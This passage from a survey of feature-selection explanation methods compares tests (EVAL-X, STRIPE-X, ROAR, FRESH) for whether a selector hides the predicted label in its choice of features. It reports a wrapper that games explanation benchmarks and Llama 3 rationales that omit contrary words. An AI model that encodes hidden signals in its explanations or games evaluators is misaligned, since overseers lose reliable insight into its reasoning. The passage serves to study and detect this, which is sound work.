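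Dai and Goebel therefore prefer to judge rationales by how accurately the predictor classifies from a limited number of words. This avoids penalizing a faithful explanation of a biased model, but a selector that encoded the class in its choice of words would also score very well. In their method, a small "student" model learns to copy both the selections and the predictions of a larger "teacher". On IMDB, a small BERT student reached 90.6% accuracy with about 10% of the words, compared with 88.1% without a teacher and 88.9% for the same kind of network reading the full text. The full-text network had no teacher, so the student's lead over it may come from copying the teacher's predictions rather than from selecting especially good words.

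They acknowledge that the two networks can still develop covert signals, but suggest that training the student to copy a validated teacher limits its ability to develop its own. The teacher's selections would have to be free of such signals to begin with, because the student will copy any they contain.

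## Testing whether an explanation hides information in its selection

Comparing selections with human annotations can miss a selector that encodes the label in its choice of plausible words. Several other tests measure how well a predictor recovers the label from a masked input. They differ in what the predictor was trained on and whether it receives the selected features or the remaining ones.

### Asking the original model

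Post-hoc accuracy, which Chen and colleagues used for L2X, measures how often the original model predicts the same label when given only the selected features as it does when given the full input. It requires no new training, so no predictor can learn to infer the label from which features were selected, but the masked inputs are out-of-distribution for the original model.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this problem can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered the same way was 63.5% accurate. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information, but the original network could not use it.

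ERASER, a benchmark for text explanations, uses a finer measure than accuracy. Write f for the probability the model gives to the label it predicted from the whole text. The benchmark has two scores, given here so that higher is better for both:

sufficiency = f(selected words) − f(whole text)

comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(remaining words)

Their sum is f(selected words) − f(remaining words), which cannot exceed 1.

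Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised both scores without changing the explanations or nearly all of the predictions on whole texts. They wrapped the model in a second classifier that recognizes whether an input is a whole text, a set of selected words or a set of remaining words, and which label it belongs to. The wrapper sends whole texts to the original model and gives the label a probability of 1 for selected words and 0 for remaining words. On the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, this raised the summed score of randomly chosen words from −0.29 to 0.47. The best real explanation method scored 0.11 without the wrapper.

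This trick requires control over the model, so someone comparing explainers on a model they trained themselves need not worry about it. It matters more if a company reports such scores for its own model.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to avoid testing a network on inputs unlike its training data. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average color, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the ranking. To check the method, Hooker and colleagues used artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16 and ranked the informative features last, the worst possible order. The accuracy of a model that was not retrained still fell quickly as features were removed, but with retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12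 useless features were gone.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, which required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, 2,700 in total. All three basic gradient methods did worse than random rankings.

Part of that result may come from the test itself. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), note that ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores and leaves those with large negative scores, which are often part of the object. Suppose a patch of feathers raises a network's raw score for "kite" by 1 and its raw scores for other birds by 2. The probability of "kite" may then fall, which gives the feathers a negative score. ROAR would leave them in the picture, and the new network could learn to recognize kites from them. This problem affects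 signed scores such as those of FastSHAP, but not the selection probabilities of L2X or INVASE, which are never negative.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that ROAR is also biased toward blurry maps. Processing an attribution map without using the model or the data cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the map's ROAR score. This is probably because following a blurry map removes whole regions, while following a sharper one leaves neighboring pixels from which a network can guess what is missing. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects.

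Redundant features are also a problem for ROAR. If two columns always match, removing one doesn't lower the retrained model's accuracy, so identifying it doesn't improve an explanation's ROAR score until the other is removed too.

Jethani and colleagues object that ROAR's retrained network can learn a code from the masks. This would inflate the score in a test that keeps the selected features, but ROAR removes them and gives better scores for lower accuracy. Suppose L2X marks each digit with one pixel. After ROAR removes that pixel, the new network will still recognize the digit from the other 783, so ROAR would give this code a very bad score.

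The objection does apply to the opposite test, keep-and-retrain, where the new network sees only the top-ranked features. Hooker and colleagues found that this test barely distinguished between the methods. Cai and colleagues prefer it because it avoids the problem with negative scores. Their fastest version retrains only the original network's last layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs, which makes it about 100 times faster.

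Cai and colleagues argue that keeping features works better because it consistently ranked Integrated Gradients first on three small datasets, as they expected from theory. But theory may be a poor standard here, since Integrated Gradients did little better than random on a larger transformer. They did not test for encoding. Retraining only the last layer may make some codes harder to learn, but a jointly trained selector that marks each class with a different pixel could still score very well.

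### Training a classifier only on the selected text

FRESH, introduced by Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, is a way of building a classifier rather than a test, though others have treated it as one. It has three stages:

1. Train a model on whole texts and compute an importance score for each word, for example from attention or gradients.
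2. Keep the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken passage.
3. Train a new classifier on the kept text alone.

The new classifier receives only the kept text, so Jain and colleagues call that text a faithful explanation of its predictions. With 30% of each film review, it reached an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full reviews. This result is weaker evidence about the selection than it seems, because people who read a random unbroken 30% of a review guessed its sentiment correctly 84% of the time, compared with 92% for the passages FRESH chose.

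FRESH doesn't train the selector to help the new classifier, so training doesn't reward the selector for encoding the label in its choice of words. But a model computes the importance scores from the whole text, so the choice of words can still depend on that model's prediction. If the first stage happened to keep "film" from positive reviews and "this" from negative ones, the new classifier would learn to predict the label from those words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't readily show why it selected a particular passage.

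Puli and colleagues describe FRESH as a test that deletes the selected features and predicts the label from the rest. In the original FRESH, the classifier trains and predicts on the selected text, so their formal result about FRESH applies to a different procedure. Both versions fail on the three-bit example, as shown below.

### A predictor that has never seen the selector

EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, gives the selected features to a predictor trained on randomly masked inputs, which could not have learned what a particular selector's choices mean. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's own predictor was 75% accurate from the selected regions. EVAL-X's predictor was 54% accurate from the same regions, little better than guessing.

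A low score could also mean that EVAL-X is a poor predictor, since one network has to handle every possible subset. Jethani and colleagues checked this on the synthetic datasets S1 to S3, where 11 features give 2,048 subsets. They trained a separate network for each subset and used it to score every selection of that subset. The table gives AUROC.

| Dataset and scorer | REAL-X | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
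|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, EVAL-X | 0.774 | 0.742 | 0.740 | 0.762 |
| S1, separate networks | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.767 | 0.773 |
| S2, EVAL-X | 0.804 | 0.771 | 0.783 | 0.773 |
| S2, separate networks | 0.807 | 0.776 | 0.788 | 0.777 |
| S3, EVAL-X | 0.873 | 0.848 | 0.868 | 0.867 |
| S3, separate networks | 0.876 | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.870 |

EVAL-X always gives the lower figure, by at most 0.005 on S2 and S3 and by 0.011 to 0.027 on S1. REAL-X ranks first on either figure, but L2X and INVASE swap ranks on S1, so a gap of a few thousandths means little. The check is infeasible on an MNIST image, which has 2^784 pixel subsets.

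### When a selection counts as encoding

To say which of these tests detect encoding, Puli and colleagues needed a formal definition of it. In their definition, an explanation encodes if, for more than a negligible share of inputs,

p(y | x_S, S chosen) ≠ p(y | x_S)

An explanation hides information in its selection when someone who already knows the values of the selected features can still learn something about the label from the fact that the selector chose them. This can happen only if the values leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose those features, and resolving that doubt changes the probability of the label.

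A selector that always keeps the same features never encodes, because a fixed choice carries no information. A selector that keeps feature 1 or feature 2 depending on a column of pure noise doesn't encode either. Its choice is unpredictable but reveals nothing about the label.

If an explanation does not encode, its displayed values alone support exactly the same prediction as the whole explanation, so a reader can take them at face value. Puli and colleagues call this "what you see is what you get".

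They describe three ways to violate it. One is position-based encoding, in which the location of the selected feature carries the label. In their example, the task is to distinguish pneumonia from a cold, and the selector shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair color otherwise, though neither feature is a symptom.

Prediction-based encoding is less obvious because the selected value looks like evidence for the right answer. Suppose a review reads "The movie was not great, but the day was terrible", and "terrible" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "not great". A selector that correctly classifies the full review could pick "terrible" to signal a negative verdict on the film, although the word describes the day. If a similar review called the day "terrible" but praised the film, the selector would pick something else. The selection of "terrible" therefore carries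 more information about the verdict than the word alone.

In marginal encoding, a selector omits control-flow features. For example, it might show the heart image or the chest X-ray but hide the troponin result that determined which one it showed.

### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues call a test a weak detector if no encoding explanation can achieve the test's best possible score. A strong detector must also score every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. Weak detection is enough if you can search all explanations for the best one, but strong detection matters when you are comparing a few imperfect explanations, or explanations with a strict length limit.

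The tests differ on the three-bit example, in which c decides whether the label follows a or b. The table gives the log-likelihood that a perfect predictor of each kind would reach. A low value in the second column is good under a ROAR-style test, while high values are good under the other tests.

| Features kept | New predictor trained on the rest | New predictor trained on the kept features | EVAL-X |
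|---|---|---|---|
| bit in use and c (does not encode) | −0.693 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| bit in use (encodes) | −0.693 | −0.325 | −0.441 |
| always c (does not encode) | −0.509 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| c when the bit in use is 1, otherwise nothing (encodes) | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.693 |

Puli and colleagues use the second row as a counterexample to ROAR and to FRESH as they describe it. As with complement control, the remaining features contain no information about the label. The missing bit's position reveals c, but c alone doesn't help predict the label. This encoding selection therefore gets the best possible score, so neither test is even a weak detector.

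The original FRESH fails on the same row because its classifier can learn that the label usually equals whichever bit it receives. The third column also gives a perfect score to the pure code in the last row, but the test on the remaining features detects that code.

EVAL-X is a weak detector if its predictor is perfect. The proof starts from the gap between its score for a selection and the best possible score, which is the average of

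KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) )

over all inputs, where S is the set chosen for x. No term can be negative, so the gap closes only if p(y | x) = p(y | x_S) for practically every input. Now take all inputs that share the values x_S and for which the selector chose S. Each has the label distribution p(y | x_S), so their average does too. But that average is p(y | x_S, S chosen). The choice of S therefore adds nothing, and the explanation does not encode.

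EVAL-X is not a strong detector, because it scores the bit in use at −0.441, above the constant choice of c at −0.693. It is debatable whether this is a fault. The constant choice hides nothing but is useless, and so is an empty explanation, which also scores −0.693. A strong detector must score both of them above an explanation that shows a relevant feature but hides why it is relevant. Someone auditing a model for hidden influences might accept that ranking, but a doctor who wants to know which image to look at probably would not.

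### Raising the EVAL-X score with a code

Hsia and colleagues showed that explanations built only to signal a prediction can do well on EVAL-X. For each word, they compared how often it appeared in positive and in negative film reviews. To explain a prediction, they listed the review's words that were most typical of the predicted label. They used no other information from the model, which was 92.5% accurate. EVAL-X was 61.5% accurate when given one such word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred. They counted an accuracy drop of more than 10% as detection, so the ten-word lists went undetected.

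It is unsurprising that these words scored well, since words typical of negative reviews are evidence of a negative review. But the lists leave out evidence against the predicted label. If the model classifies a mixed review as negative, the reader sees the complaints and none of the praise.

Hsia and colleagues' second attack searches for a single word that makes EVAL-X output the predicted label. With access to EVAL-X, its accuracy on these explanations exactly matches the model's whenever a suitable word exists. Without access, they trained four imitations of EVAL-X from different random seeds and combined them by voting. EVAL-X was then 84.0% accurate from one word, compared with 89.0% for a classifier that decoded the same explanations.

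The proof of weak detection concerns log-likelihood, but Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC, so these attacks don't contradict it. Those two measures depend on which cases get higher probabilities, not on how high the probabilities are. In the three-bit example, hiding c lowers the log-likelihood of EVAL-X but changes neither its accuracy nor its AUROC. Puli and colleagues found in simulations that several encoding selections matched the best possible explanation on both measures. Jethani and colleagues also reported accuracy and AUROC. Because these measures can miss encoding, anyone using EVAL-X to look for it should also compute the log-likelihood.

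Log-likelihood doesn't protect against errors in EVAL-X. Puli and colleagues give an extreme example in which the label depends on features 2 and 3, while features 1 and 4 are noise. Suppose a badly trained EVAL-X always predicts 1 when given only feature 1 and 0 when given only feature 4. A selector that keeps feature 1 for positive examples and feature 4 for negative ones gets a perfect score. Real errors are smaller, but a selector trained against a predictor, or an attacker searching through words, will tend to find them.

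### STRIPE-X: charging for what the choice reveals

STRIPE-X, the strong detector that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X log-likelihood. For a given set S, let E_S be 1 if the selector chooses S for an input and 0 if it chooses another set. The penalty uses the mutual information

I( E_S ; y | x_S )

which is how much learning E_S reduces uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the selected values. Its average over all explanations, called ENCODE-METER, is zero exactly when the explanations do not encode. The full score is

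STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · ENCODE-METER

The three-bit example shows how large the penalty can be. Someone who sees only that a = 1 gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.611. Learning whether the selector chose a changes that probability to 0.9 or 0.5, each equally likely, and the average entropy falls to 0.509. ENCODE-METER is the difference, 0.102. At α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues use throughout, the score for selecting the bit in use falls from −0.441 to −2.48. Selecting c as a pure code has an ENCODE-METER of 0.368, and its score falls to −8.05. Always selecting c incurs no penalty, and neither does selecting the bit in use together with c.

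The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector compares every explanation with −H(y), the log-likelihood of predicting from the class frequencies alone:

1. If an explanation does not encode, predicting from its values is the same as predicting from the whole explanation. This can't be worse on average than using the class frequencies, so its score is at least −H(y).
2. If an explanation encodes, its EVAL-X score is at most −H(y | x), the score for predicting from the full input.
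3. Its STRIPE-X score is therefore below −H(y) once α · ENCODE-METER exceeds H(y) − H(y | x), which is the mutual information between the input and the label.

The α needed in step 3 depends on the explanation. For the bit in use, α = 2.5 is enough to bring the score below −H(y). But suppose a selector keeps both the bit in use and c for 90% of inputs, and drops c for a random 10%. This selector still encodes, but its ENCODE-METER is only about 0.0006. At α = 20 it scores −0.35, far above the constant choice of c, and α would have to be nearly 600 for it to score lower. No fixed α is large enough for every explanation, so STRIPE-X with α = 20 does not fully meet the definition of a strong detector.

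Step 1 gives a more dependable rule because it holds for any α. If the estimates are accurate, a score below −H(y) proves that an explanation encodes, but an explanation that scores above −H(y) may still encode.

### Results on pictures and language models

Puli and colleagues tested STRIPE-X on simulated data and on the pictures in which a color patch determines whether the label comes from the upper or lower animal. They built each kind of encoding by hand, so they knew which explanations should fail. Higher is better in every column of the table, and −H(y) is −0.69. The ROAR column is the loss of a predictor trained on the remaining patches.

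| Patches shown | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| color and the animal that sets the label | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| always the lower animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| position-based encoding | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| prediction-based encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| marginal encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the encoding explanations its top score. EVAL-X ranks the full explanation first but scores those two above the explanation that always selects the lower animal. Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69.

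Marginal encoding falls only 0.18 below that line. Its drop from −0.41 to −0.87 at α = 20 implies an estimated ENCODE-METER of 0.023. If the networks could recognize cats and dogs perfectly, the value would be 0.216, more than nine times as high. Small, blurry animal patches probably account for some of this difference and poor estimation for the rest. With α = 5, marginal encoding would have scored about −0.53, above the constant choice. Puli and colleagues say that α = 20 ranked the known encoding explanations below the known honest ones in all their experiments. That ranking might not hold on a new task, where nobody has labeled the explanations in advance.

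STRIPE-X then flagged the explanations that Llama 3 gave for its verdicts on short film reviews. Their EVAL-X score was −0.497, which alone would not have raised suspicion. ENCODE-METER was 0.114, so the STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below −0.69. Puli and colleagues then read the explanations and found the pattern of omission described earlier. For a review that called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", Llama 3 listed only "hollow". When the next sentence swapped the adjectives, it listed only "resplendent".

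The prompt instructed Llama 3 to include every word it had looked at, but also to select as few words as possible. The omission may partly reflect the second instruction, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often language models omit such words when they aren't told to keep the list short. The result still matters because some researchers use these lists to train smaller models, which could learn to ignore the sentence that reverses the adjectives.

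### What STRIPE-X costs and where it can fail

STRIPE-X needs a second network in addition to EVAL-X. This network receives the values in S and predicts whether the selector chose S, both with and without the label. If the label improves the prediction, the choice and the label are related, and the average KL divergence between the two predictions estimates ENCODE-METER. The same EVAL-X can be used for every explainer, but the second network must be trained separately on each explainer's choices.

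This took little compute in the published experiments. Training and evaluation on the image data, with 8,000 training images, took 20 minutes on one GPU. The film reviews took under two hours, including the time Llama 3 needed to write its explanations. Puli and colleagues also describe a version that avoids retraining. It uses a generative model to fill in the hidden features many times, runs the explainer on each completed input, and checks how often the explainer chooses S again. That version depends on realistic completions and runs the explainer many more times, which would be slow for a method such as LIME.

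Both experiments involved very few different selections. Each hand-built explanation of the pictures used at most two sets of patches. For the reviews, Puli and colleagues kept only the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 of 10,000 reviews. A selector that works on single pixels may never choose the same set twice, so the second network would have almost no examples of any one selection to learn from.

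Perfect estimates would not solve this, because ENCODE-METER is computed for one exact set at a time. Suppose a selector marks each of ten equally common digits with its own uninformative pixel. ENCODE-METER is then 0.325, and the penalty at α = 20 is 6.5. If the selector instead chooses at random among 78 pixels reserved for each digit, its choice reveals the digit just as surely. But each pixel is now chosen so rarely that learning the selector did not choose it gives almost no information about the digit. ENCODE-METER falls to 0.003 and the penalty to 0.06. EVAL-X would still detect this code, because the pixels' values don't help predict the digit. A selector that mixed such a code with some real evidence could score well above −H(y) on both tests.

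## REAL-X: training the predictor without sight of the selections

EVAL-X evaluates a selector only after training. In the same 2021 paper, Jethani and colleagues proposed REAL-X, which uses the same kind of random-mask predictor during training. The selector is still rewarded for selections that predict the label, but the network that computes the reward is never trained on those selections.

### Two objectives in one training loop

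REAL-X gives each network its own objective. The selector adjusts its weights to maximize

E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ · (number of ones in s) ]

where the selector draws the mask s by flipping a coin for each feature, with its own probability π_i of keeping it. The predictor q adjusts its weights to maximize

E[ log q(y | m(x, r)) ]

where the mask r comes from fair coins. The selector's formula is the same as in joint training, but the predictor no longer helps to maximize it.

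The user supplies labeled examples and sets λ, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples with their labels.
2. For each example, flip a fair coin per feature to get r.
3. For each example, run the selector and draw s, along with two sets of continuous numbers, z and z̃, that step 5 needs.
4. Update the predictor to raise the average of log q(y | m(x, r)).
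5. Update the selector to raise its own objective, without changing the predictor.

The selector is the only output.

Only step 4 updates the predictor, and it does not use s. This breaks the feedback through which the two networks develop a private code. If the selector starts to keep one pixel more often for 7s, the random masks still keep that pixel equally often for every digit. The predictor therefore learns only from the pixel's value, so keeping the pixel as a signal for 7 does not help the selector.

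The predictor can also finish training before the selector starts. Senetaire and colleagues point out that the two schedules are equivalent, because the predictor's loss doesn't depend on the selector's weights. Jethani and colleagues found that this version performed about as well. Training the predictor first seems better in practice, because the selector never has to learn from a half-trained predictor and the same predictor can be reused for every value of λ.

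### A less noisy gradient

Step 5 needs a gradient, but backpropagation can't pass through the selector's random binary choices. INVASE's score-function gradient is correct on average but noisy, while L2X's softened masks give a less noisy gradient for a slightly different problem. *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) combines the two approaches, and REAL-X uses its estimator.

For each feature, the selector draws a number u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

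z_i = log( π_i / (1 − π_i) ) + log( u_i / (1 − u_i) )

The mask keeps feature i if z_i is positive, which happens with probability π_i. A softened mask instead uses σ(z_i/τ), a number between 0 and 1 that approaches the hard choice as the temperature τ falls. The second set of numbers, z̃, is a fresh draw from the values of z that give the same hard mask.

Write F for the score inside the selector's objective. The gradient estimate is

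[ F(s) − F(soft z̃) ] · ∇log π(s | x) + ∇F(soft z) − ∇F(soft z̃)

The first term is the score-function gradient, except that it multiplies the noisy factor ∇log π by the hard mask's score minus the softened mask's score, instead of by the hard mask's score alone. Suppose the hard mask keeps only "boring" and scores −0.27, while the softened mask keeps 95% of the word and scores −0.29. The multiplier is then 0.02 instead of −0.27. Subtracting the softened score changes the average of the first term, but the last two terms cancel this change exactly, so the whole estimate is still correct on average.

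A quantity subtracted in this way is called a control variate, and INVASE's baseline is a simpler one. According to *Latent Variable Modelling Using Variational Autoencoders* (2022), a survey, the softened version works well because its gradient closely tracks that of the hard version when the two masks are similar. The estimate is also unbiased at any temperature τ, so training can adjust τ to minimize noise. The predictor never trained on partly hidden features, so its output for a softened mask may be odd, but this only adds noise because the correction cancels on average whatever the outputs are.

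In timings by Ellinson and colleagues on the 11-feature datasets, REAL-X took 1 minute and 16 seconds, INVASE took nearly 79 minutes, and L2X took 3 seconds. REAL-X's better gradient may explain part of its speed advantage over INVASE, but INVASE also ran for 10,000 epochs.

### Enlarged hearts on chest X-rays

On MNIST, REAL-X lost much less accuracy than the joint methods when EVAL-X scored their selections. Jethani and colleagues repeated the comparison on the detection of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Doctors diagnose it by comparing the greatest width of the heart with the width of the chest cavity and by examining the heart's outline. A good explanation should therefore include the edges of the heart and the chest cavity.

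Jethani and colleagues took 5,600 X-rays from a public collection of 112,120, including all 2,776 that showed cardiomegaly, and used 5,000 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. The selectors chose 16 by 16 blocks instead of single pixels. They tuned every method with the same 5% accuracy rule as on MNIST. The last column gives the average rank from two radiologists, where 1 is best.

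| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X | AUROC, EVAL-X | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 75.0% | 70.3% | 0.777 | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% | 0.595 | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 74.3% | 52.3% | 0.548 | 2.85 |
| L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.581 | 3.57 |
| Whole image | 78.0% | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |

With their own predictors, REAL-X and L2X both classified 225 of the 300 test images correctly. With EVAL-X, REAL-X's selections still gave 211 correct answers, but L2X's gave only 162. Each accuracy has a standard error of just under three percentage points, so REAL-X's 16-point lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the differences among the other three methods could easily be due to chance.

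EVAL-X is a favorable test for REAL-X because it trains its predictor the same way as the predictor used to train REAL-X's selector. The radiologists' judgments don't have this bias. Each radiologist viewed the four methods' selections for the same 50 test images in random order and ranked them, with ties allowed, by whether they gave enough information to diagnose cardiomegaly. REAL-X's average rank of 1.08 over 100 rankings means that it came first, alone or tied, at least 92 times.

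That result is too lopsided to be due to the choice of 50 images. But only two radiologists took part, and they judged a single condition with well-known visible signs. The question also favored larger selections, since more blocks show more of the heart. REAL-X, INVASE and BASE-X all used a λ of 2.5, but a code takes fewer blocks than real evidence, so REAL-X may well have kept more blocks. The results table doesn't give the number each method kept.

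The radiologists also clearly preferred BASE-X to L2X, although EVAL-X could extract almost no usable information from either method's selections. The selected blocks may look medically sensible without containing enough information for EVAL-X to make a diagnosis, or EVAL-X may be poor at using a few blocks that a radiologist can read.

### One predictor for every subset

REAL-X tends to select more irrelevant features than INVASE. On S1, 1.3% of the features INVASE selected were irrelevant, compared with 10.7% for REAL-X, or roughly one irrelevant feature in every two explanations. The table gives true positive and false discovery rates in percent. For the last two rows, Ellinson and colleagues replaced the random features with real data from 30,000 credit card customers, mostly bills and payments from consecutive months. They used age as the control-flow feature and still generated the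 labels from the formulas, so the relevant features are known.

| | S1 (Syn4) | S2 (Syn5) | S3 (Syn6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues | 98 / 11 | 97 / 6 | 94 / 3 |
| INVASE, Jethani and colleagues | 81 / 1 | 80 / 3 | 86 / 1 |
| REAL-X, Ellinson and colleagues | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 |
| INVASE, Ellinson and colleagues | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 |
| REAL-X, credit data | 63 / 35 | 79 / 41 | 48 / 38 |
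| INVASE, credit data | 58 / 31 | 80 / 28 | 73 / 31 |

Jethani and colleagues attribute the extra false discoveries to the requirement that the predictor work with random selections. In the synthetic data, a perfect random-mask predictor would give the selector no reason to keep an irrelevant feature. REAL-X kept X11 in every example, and once X11 and the relevant features are known, the other features carry no information about the label. Keeping one would incur the penalty λ without improving the prediction. The false discoveries must therefore come from errors in the predictor or incomplete training of the selector.

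Predictor errors are probably a large part of the cause. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with a separate network trained for each subset. On REAL-X's selections, EVAL-X's AUROC was 0.024 lower than the separate networks' on S1, but only 0.003 lower on S2 and S3. REAL-X also has the most false discoveries on S1. Half of the examples in S1 depend on the product of X1 and X2, and a random mask reveals X1, X2 and X11 together only one time in eight.

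Ellinson and colleagues point out that the predictor has to be expressive enough to handle any subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. A joint predictor has an easier task because it only has to handle the subsets its selector chooses. On S1, a perfect selector would use just two of the 2,048 possible subsets, so nearly all the random masks train the predictor on subsets that such a selector would never choose.

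A selector that cannot encode the prediction in its selections does not necessarily choose better features. On the credit data, REAL-X had more false discoveries than INVASE on all three tasks and found far fewer of the relevant features on Syn6. Even on Syn2, where the same four features are relevant for every customer, it found only 49% of them, while INVASE found them all. REAL-X's predictions on Syn2 were still slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.878 versus 0.863. Some of the features it missed may have been redundant, since one month's bill may have stood in for another.

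Ellinson and colleagues also link REAL-X's weaker predictions to a mismatch between training, where random masks hide about half the features, and later use, where the predictor receives much sparser selections. The mismatch is mild with 11 features, since about 11% of random masks keep three or fewer. With 100 features, only about one mask in 25,000 keeps 30 or fewer.

Random masks that favor small subsets, like FastSHAP's, would reduce this mismatch without letting a code form, because they don't depend on the input or the label. But the predictor would still have to learn to predict from an enormous number of subsets.

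### How a strong penalty brings encoding back

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but the selector's choice of features can still reveal information that their values do not. The selector would not encode if it reached the best possible log-likelihood under a perfect random-mask predictor. However, the sparsity penalty rewards selecting fewer features even when this lowers the log-likelihood, so the selector may not reach that optimum.

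The three-bit example, in which c decides whether the label follows a or b, shows when this leads to encoding. Puli and colleagues don't vary λ in this example, but the effect of a penalty can be calculated from their result on EVAL-X. Assuming a perfect predictor, REAL-X's objective is the log-likelihood given earlier (−0.325 for c and the bit in use, −0.441 for that bit alone and −0.693 for no features) minus λ for each selected feature.

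| λ | Bit in use and c | Bit in use alone | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.425 | −0.491 | −0.693 |
| 0.15 | −0.625 | −0.591 | −0.693 |
| 0.20 | −0.725 | −0.641 | −0.693 |
| 0.30 | −0.925 | −0.741 | −0.693 |

Adding c raises the log-likelihood by 0.116 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so keeping it improves the objective only if λ is below 0.116. The bit in use raises the log-likelihood by 0.252 nats on its own. When λ is between these two values, REAL-X's objective is highest if the selector keeps the bit in use and drops c, and this selection is an encoding explanation. When λ is above 0.252, the objective is highest if the selector keeps nothing. That selection explains nothing, though it also hides no information.

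When a and b agree, keeping either one gives the same score, but the encoding remains. However the selector breaks these ties, the label equals the displayed bit 90% of the time, while the bit's value alone implies only a 70% probability of a match.

Unlike in joint training, dropping c increases the prediction loss here, so a small enough λ keeps c in the explanation. But no single λ does this for all data. Without the 10% noise, the label would always equal the bit in use, and encoding would occur for λ between 0.288 and 0.405.

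A strict limit on the number of features has the same effect, as when Puli and colleagues restricted REAL-X to one feature or image patch. For the simulated data, they searched for the selection with the highest average log-likelihood for each input instead of training a selector network, so REAL-X omitted the control-flow feature because of the objective and the limit, not poor training. REAL-X's selections had STRIPE-X scores below −0.69, the threshold for encoding, on both the simulated data and the images.

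The 5% accuracy rule that Jethani and colleagues used to choose λ for images could make this kind of encoding more likely. In the three-bit example, dropping c doesn't lower the random-mask predictor's accuracy, so the rule would lead to a λ that drops it. Tuning on log-likelihood instead would reveal the effect of dropping c.

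## Other repairs: random replacement, imputation and step-by-step unmasking

A code works only if the selector's choices depend on something it doesn't reveal, the predictor's input shows which features were chosen, and the predictor has learned what each choice means. REAL-X keeps the predictor from learning what the choices mean, but its predictor must then handle every possible subset of features. Other repairs let the two networks train together. LEX and Hide&Seek replace hidden features with realistic values, so that the predictor can't easily tell which values are real. SUWR restricts the selector's input.

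### Filling the gaps with plausible values

LEX (latent variable as explanation), the framework of Senetaire and colleagues, treats the mask as an unobserved random variable in a statistical model. The selector draws a mask s, a random procedure fills in the hidden features to give a complete input x̃, and the predictor q reads x̃. The model's probability for a label is the average over masks and fillings:

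p(y | x) = Σ_s π(s | x) · E[ q(y | x̃) ]

Training maximizes the sum of log p(y | x) over the examples, with either a sparsity penalty or a fixed number of selected features.

L2X fits this framework if each mask comes from k repeated draws and masked features are filled with zeros. However, L2X maximizes the average of log q over masks, while LEX maximizes the logarithm of the average of q. By Jensen's inequality, L2X's objective is therefore a lower bound on the LEX log-likelihood. Senetaire and colleagues derive similar bounds for INVASE, REAL-X and the rationale method of Lei and colleagues.

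Suppose a review has two equally likely masks, and the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with one and 0.1 with the other. LEX averages the probabilities to 0.5 and then takes the log, which gives −0.69, while L2X averages the two log probabilities, which gives −1.20. L2X therefore penalizes a mask that fails on its own more heavily, which seems preferable if the reader will see only one mask.

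The ideal way to fill in hidden values is to draw them from their distribution given the visible ones. If a predictor is correct on complete inputs, its average prediction over such fillings is exactly p(y | x_S), and it never has to learn to handle missing values. With a constant filling, the best possible predictor can have abrupt jumps that are hard for a neural network to fit. Senetaire and colleagues therefore recommend multiple imputation, filling in the hidden values at random, several times if possible.

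Sampling the hidden features exactly, given the visible ones, is easy only when the features have a simple distribution. For images of digits, one approach was to fit a mixture of simple distributions, choose a component that matched the visible pixels, and draw the hidden pixels from it. A cruder option copies the hidden values from a random example and ignores the visible ones.

They first tested LEX on S1 to S3, where the features are independent, so a fresh normal draw replaces a hidden feature with a value from the correct distribution. They compared this with filling in zeros, as L2X and INVASE do, and with filling in zeros and training the predictor on random masks, as REAL-X does. Random draws generally gave better selections when the number of selected features was close to or above five, the most that any example needs, although the results on S2 varied a lot between runs.

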